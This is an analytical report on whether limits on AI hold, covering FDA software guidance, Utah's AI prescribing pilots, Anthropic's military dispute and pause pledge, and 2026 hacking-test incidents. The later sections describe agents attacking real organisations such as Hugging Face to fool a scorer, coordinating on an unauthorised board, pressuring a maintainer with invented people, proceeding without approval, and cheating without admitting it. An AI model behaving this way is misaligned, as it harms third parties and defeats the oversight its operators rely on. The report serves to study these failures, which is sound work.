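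Industry and politicians had pressed the FDA to revise its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law. The FDA had defended some of its older positions only a year before the revision, when it rejected a petition against them. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment. It quotes the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, who wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

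Covington's lawyers think the FDA kept its overall approach, and they are probably right, because doctors must still be able to review the basis for a recommendation. But both changes make that review harder in practice, since a doctor who sees only one option has nothing to compare it with, and there is little time to look into it in an emergency. The law also requires only that doctors be able to check the software, so a program would still qualify if most of them accepted its recommendations without reading the basis for them.

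The single-recommendation policy is also weaker than a change in the law. It is a promise of "enforcement discretion", which means the FDA still regards the software as a device but doesn't plan to act against it. A future commissioner could withdraw the promise without going to Congress.

### An AI doctor's assistant that renews prescriptions

Doctronic, a start-up founded in 2023, shows how a specialised product can move from giving advice to performing a task. Patients across the United States use its online service to consult an AI system first, and can then see a physician. The AI could discuss symptoms, but by law a licensed person had to write any prescription. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that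 it did not plan to intervene.

Utah's reasons were cost and a shortage of care. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's Department of Commerce, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped to learn where AI could be used responsibly in "low-risk interactions". Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle argues that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from the difficulty of getting a prescription. His company sells a renewal service, so he has a commercial interest in these figures. Part of the difficulty he describes is that patients can't afford their drugs, which a quicker renewal would not fix.

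Utah announced its pilot of Doctronic's prescription-renewal system in January 2026. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to a contract. A patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the system checks their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The contract covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. Doctronic also excluded all injections.

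The approval step was always meant to be temporary. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the system would then handle that class alone. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that doctors were still reviewing every case. In the next phase, the company will check 10 per cent of cases, and after that a random sample.

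### What the doctors' reviews found

Results from the first five months suggest how the system might perform without doctors. It recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor, who considered the referral overcautious in 31 per cent of those cases.

Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, and the first physician would want more information before approving about 65 of them. The system would also hold back renewals for about 87 patients whom the physician would have approved immediately. If doctors stopped reviewing its recommendations, the 65 renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

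Doctronic also reports a more favourable figure, that in 97 per cent of cases at least one of two physicians thought renewal was appropriate. By that standard, only about 22 of the 720 renewals are doubtful. But the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair test would also have sent some of the approved renewals to a second physician.

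The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has begun an independent review. Before the pilot, the company had told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. Agreement was lower on renewals, which are a different task. IDx-DR's laboratory results had similarly overstated how well it would perform in ordinary clinics.

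No one has reported serious harm. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also says it has no robust evidence of benefits yet. Because doctors authorised every renewal in this period, the lack of serious incidents shows only that the AI and its reviewers were safe together.

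### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April it asked the state to suspend the program, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and adjust the dose if needed. The state refused, saying that doctors still reviewed every case. It later set up a joint working group with the board, and it removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

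Doctronic's founders told Fortune they hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, if the system proved safe, and Pavelle has since mentioned injected diabetes drugs. Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the renewals it now holds back. The state's office agrees that less caution would eventually help patients but says it isn't rushing. Tuning is harder for outsiders to notice than a longer drug list, because the system approves more on its own judgment while its permitted tasks stay the same.

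Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, calls this kind of expansion "scope creep". She warns that once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny than at first. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports this warning and her complaint that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a bad renewal injures someone. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician, which partly answers her complaint.

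The ban on new prescriptions still applied to Doctronic, but on 5 October 2026, nine months after the first announcement, Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne. The app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face, then uses the score and the patient's medical history to pick one of eight creams or gels. It costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

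Physicians will review fewer of Nolla's prescriptions in stages, according to HealthDay. For the first 100 patients, the app can't send a prescription to a pharmacy until a physician has reviewed it. For the next 400, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews the prescriptions each week. After that, a physician checks only a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent. At every stage, each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it.

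Holland & Knight report that before each reduction in physician review, Nolla's AI must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a sign that the patient should not have the drug. Doctronic's system would fail the 95 per cent test if only the first physician's verdict counted, but would pass if either physician's approval were enough. The result therefore depends on who does the reviewing, and the licensing board has chosen a physician to oversee Nolla's reviews.

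Monthly checks of a 10 per cent sample can easily miss unsuitable prescriptions. If the app writes 500 prescriptions in a month and five are unsuitable, a physician who checks 50 at random has only about a 40 per cent chance of seeing any of the five. That detection rate may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would be much harder to defend for heart drugs or antidepressants, and Doctronic's list includes psychiatric medicines.

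Utah approved two more pilots on the same day. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, starting with about 148 drugs, and Expect Fitness will draft home exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems. In both pilots, clinicians review the AI's work at first, and the company needs written permission to reduce the review. The American Medical Association opposes letting AI practise medicine alone. Its demand that AI meet the same standards as doctors is reasonable, even though the livelihoods of the doctors it represents are at stake.

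### Anthropic's limits on military use

A powerful customer can also pressure a company over its limits. Anthropic did not want the US military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and it built restrictions into the model. The Defense Department objected to a supplier deciding which tasks its software would perform. In February 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei refused to yield, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. The government designated it a "supply chain risk", which lets the department exclude a company's products from its work.

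Anthropic sued in two courts. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views, violating its right to free speech, and had misused a national-security law to avoid the normal process for cancelling contracts. The department said it couldn't rely on a model whose maker might block uses that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract.

Courts applying different rules have reached different results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had acted illegally and wrote that its actions came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, as Reuters' *US appeals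 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

The Washington majority held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges in the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but because the company admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, they thought the department could reasonably fear that it would add others. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

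The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. Lin's decision also stands. Anthropic said after the ruling it was considering a further appeal.

Anthropic has kept its limit but lost a major customer. The limit applies only to Claude, so the department can look for a supplier with fewer objections. The majority's reasoning may also discourage other companies from building similar restrictions into their models. Henderson's distinction between known and hidden restrictions matters because a customer can plan around a restriction it knows about, whereas a hidden one could endanger an operation.

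### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the same month, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more dangerous models, and a new version without it took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

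A serious argument for such a condition is that a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals and may make nobody safer. The same argument applies to almost any voluntary limit that costs money. But the condition also makes the pledge weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

The pledge covered the development of models rather than what a finished model may do without approval, so its removal is only indirect evidence about the stability claim. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and later in 2026 it temporarily halted some work after its models exceeded their permissions. But outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise made in advance.

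### Voluntary and legally enforced limits

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause under pressure from rivals, although it kept its limit on weapons under pressure from a government. The reason may be that Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading companies by pausing, while refusing some military uses lost it one customer. OpenAI would have faced a similar risk if it had kept its original limit on ChatGPT, since users wanted a product that did more and competitors could have offered one.

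Limits also moved where laws applied, but companies had to deal with regulators to move them. OpenAI could decide on its own to give ChatGPT a browser. Doctronic needed a contract with the state and had to report its results. The licensing board publicly opposed it, and the list of drugs later became shorter. Nolla met the board before it launched. About 40 American states now have laws on how health providers may use AI in care, according to Holland & Knight, so companies elsewhere may face similar negotiations.

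A law protects a limit on AI only while the government wants that limit. Utah waived some of its rules, the FDA chose not to enforce some of its requirements, and the Defense Department used the law against a company that wanted to keep a limit. But Holland & Knight stresses that Utah's waivers cover only enforcement by the state, so federal law still applies and injured patients can still sue.

These cases can't show how often limits last. They are prominent, well-documented examples rather than a random sample. All are American, and most come from medicine. News outlets report when a company gives its AI new powers but rarely when a hospital program does the same job as last year, so these examples probably make limits look less stable than they are. Most of the cases are also recent. Doctronic's approval step had been in place for seven months when Fierce Healthcare described it, and the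 company already planned to remove it.

| Case | Limit | Who set it | What pressed on it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Answers in text, with no actions | OpenAI, by design | Users' demands; probably competition | Dropped in steps from 2023 to 2025 |
| IDx-DR | Detects one eye disease | The FDA and the maker | Possible sales from detecting other diseases | Held since 2018 |
| Decision-support software | Doctors must be able to check its advice; normally several options | Congress and the FDA | Criticism from industry and a senator | Right to check held; rule on several options loosened in 2026 |
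| Doctronic | A licensed person authorises each prescription | State and federal law | Cost, access to care and the company's plans | Waived by Utah; doctors still reviewed every case after seven months |
| AI prescribing in Utah | No new prescriptions in the first pilot | Utah, by contract | Cost and access to care | Held for Doctronic; Utah allowed Nolla to prescribe for acne in October 2026 |
| Claude in the military | No fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic | The Defense Department | Held, but the department is removing Claude |
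| Anthropic's pause pledge | Pause development without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Competition | Dropped in February 2026 |

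## Incident reports on general agents given bounded tasks

A company can also try to limit a general agent by giving it a single, well-defined task, but such a task often leaves open how the agent should do it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute all reported trouble with agents given tasks like this. The agents were taking tests of hacking skill, in which they had to break into a program or computer set up for the purpose and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Although this goal was very narrow, some of the agents attacked real organisations.

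### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of these joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

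The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the work, but expected the automatic scorer to reject flags obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, but also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they expected, so the attack did not improve their scores.

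Neither account describes an agent with a long-term plan of its own. A narrow goal was enough when the task was impossible and the agent had a large budget for trying. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The instructions also restricted each agent to one specified weakness in its target. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then joined in. Others refused, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

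Some agents also stopped putting their assigned tasks first. They ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tests, and one wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". For a few days, their behavior came close to open-ended agency because they chose their own means and set each other sub-goals, although their shared aim was still to pass a test.

OpenAI thinks training contributed. During one of the training runs used to produce the research model, attempts to cheat by probing the environment around the test became more common, and training rewarded some of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earlier altered programming tests for much the same reason, with far smaller consequences.

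The independent inquiry also had limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove confidential details from their report, and they spent only six days on its premises. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that the model may have given them too charitable a picture of the agents' reasoning.

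### Anthropic's tests

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data.

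The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

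### The UK institute's tests

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

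AISI had given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape from anything to get online. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several off-limits systems, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet.

AISI later tested for similar behaviour in simulations, where no real project was at risk. On 28 September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

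OpenAI's own tests were more favorable. The document it published with Astra describes the model as stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the same document also describes outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks of this kind. In some of those tests, Astra asked for permission and went ahead without getting it. An approval step gives little protection if the agent decides whether to wait, which is why Hong and colleagues enforced theirs in ordinary code.

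### The reply that the tests were faulty

Anthropic argued in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. This is a reasonable defence of much of what Claude did. A person told that every computer within reach was part of an exercise might also have attacked a real one by mistake. The defence doesn't cover Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising the mistake.

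In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from tests that the same partner built with the same fault. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, this assessment contradicts the company's July explanation. If that reading is right, the faulty set-up better explains how Claude reached real systems than why it kept attacking them.

AISI's tests were also faulty, because some of the instructions wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But AISI found that agents broke the rules even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. The Hugging Face breach is the hardest to blame on faulty tests. OpenAI set impossible tasks and left security holes in its test environment, but its agents knew which method they were supposed to use and often recognised that they were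 going beyond it.

All three organisations were also testing models without the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold, and found that the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. It says its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if anyone had switched it on for these tests. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and it made the monitoring claim with hindsight. The findings still suggest that the scaffold around a model greatly affects how it behaves.

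A hundredfold reduction in attacks may not be enough for a company that runs agents on a huge scale. Suppose one task in 1,000 leads to an attack without the protections and one in 100,000 with them. A company running ten million tasks a month would still have 100 attacks each month. These rates are invented, and ordinary office tasks probably give an agent far less reason to attack anything.

Set-up mistakes also happen in ordinary workplaces. If professional testers of dangerous software can accidentally leave an internet connection open, so can a bank or a hospital. The faults excuse some of the agents' behaviour, but they also show how much a general agent's safety can depend on people setting it up without mistakes.

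### How often agents do this

A single confirmed case proves that an agent given a narrow task can attack a real organisation, but it doesn't show how often agents exceed their permissions when booking flights or editing spreadsheets. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

The rates in the tests vary widely. Anthropic's July review found one affected run in about 23,500, while AISI found about one in 12. The two sets of tests differed in their tasks and internet access, and AISI's runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions in AISI's tests came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents used what it left behind. AISI says it cannot yet judge how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

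Broader tests suggest that smaller violations are common. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat, by this definition, in 12.6 per cent of its tests. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least once, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Most cheating does far less damage than the Hugging Face breach, so this rate doesn't measure how often serious incidents occur.

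Published incidents could overstate the danger in ordinary use, because hacking tests encourage agents to attack and the testers had removed the usual safeguards. They could also understate it, because intrusions can go undetected. The two victims Anthropic had reached by its July report had not noticed theirs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were breaking out of their test environments. Anthropic's later search is more reassuring. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious as the four known incidents, but the search covered only Anthropic's records and relied on Anthropic's own model to read them.

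Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. On 23 October, AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 attempted its attack.

### Programs with nothing else to do

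A program that reads mammograms could not have caused any of these incidents, because it only takes in a scan and returns a score. If the scan is too blurred to read, the score may be wrong and a woman's cancer may go unnoticed. But the program can't search the internet for her diagnosis or tamper with the records that doctors use to check its accuracy. Likewise, when AlphaFold can't predict a protein's structure, it produces a poor one. Nobody has to instruct these programs to stay within their task, because they can't do anything else.

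Giving a general agent a narrow task therefore does not make it a bounded system in the way AlphaFold is. The agent's limits have to come from the actions its scaffold and the surrounding computers allow.

Hacking tests are an especially hard case for limits of this kind because they test an agent's ability to break into computers. An airline's booking agent has less reason to attack the software that confines it, and its developers don't need to give it a command line. Testers could use a tool that only reads a program and lists suspected weaknesses for a person to check, but then they wouldn't learn how far an attacker's agent could get on its own.

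### Training pauses

Both companies stopped some of their work after the July incidents. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the company later paused some training. OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs and tests to gather more evidence that its models would behave as intended. OpenAI says the security work caused significant costs and delays.

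OpenAI also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. Staff should stop the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules restore some human control, but only after an agent has begun to act.

OpenAI accepted these delays while competing with other companies, which somewhat supports the stability claim. The support is indirect, because the pause restricted the training of new models rather than what finished agents may do for customers. OpenAI also imposed the pause on itself after a serious breach, and could end it at any time. By late August, some of its research was already resuming under the new rules.

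Limits on what a company releases would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had never planned to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.
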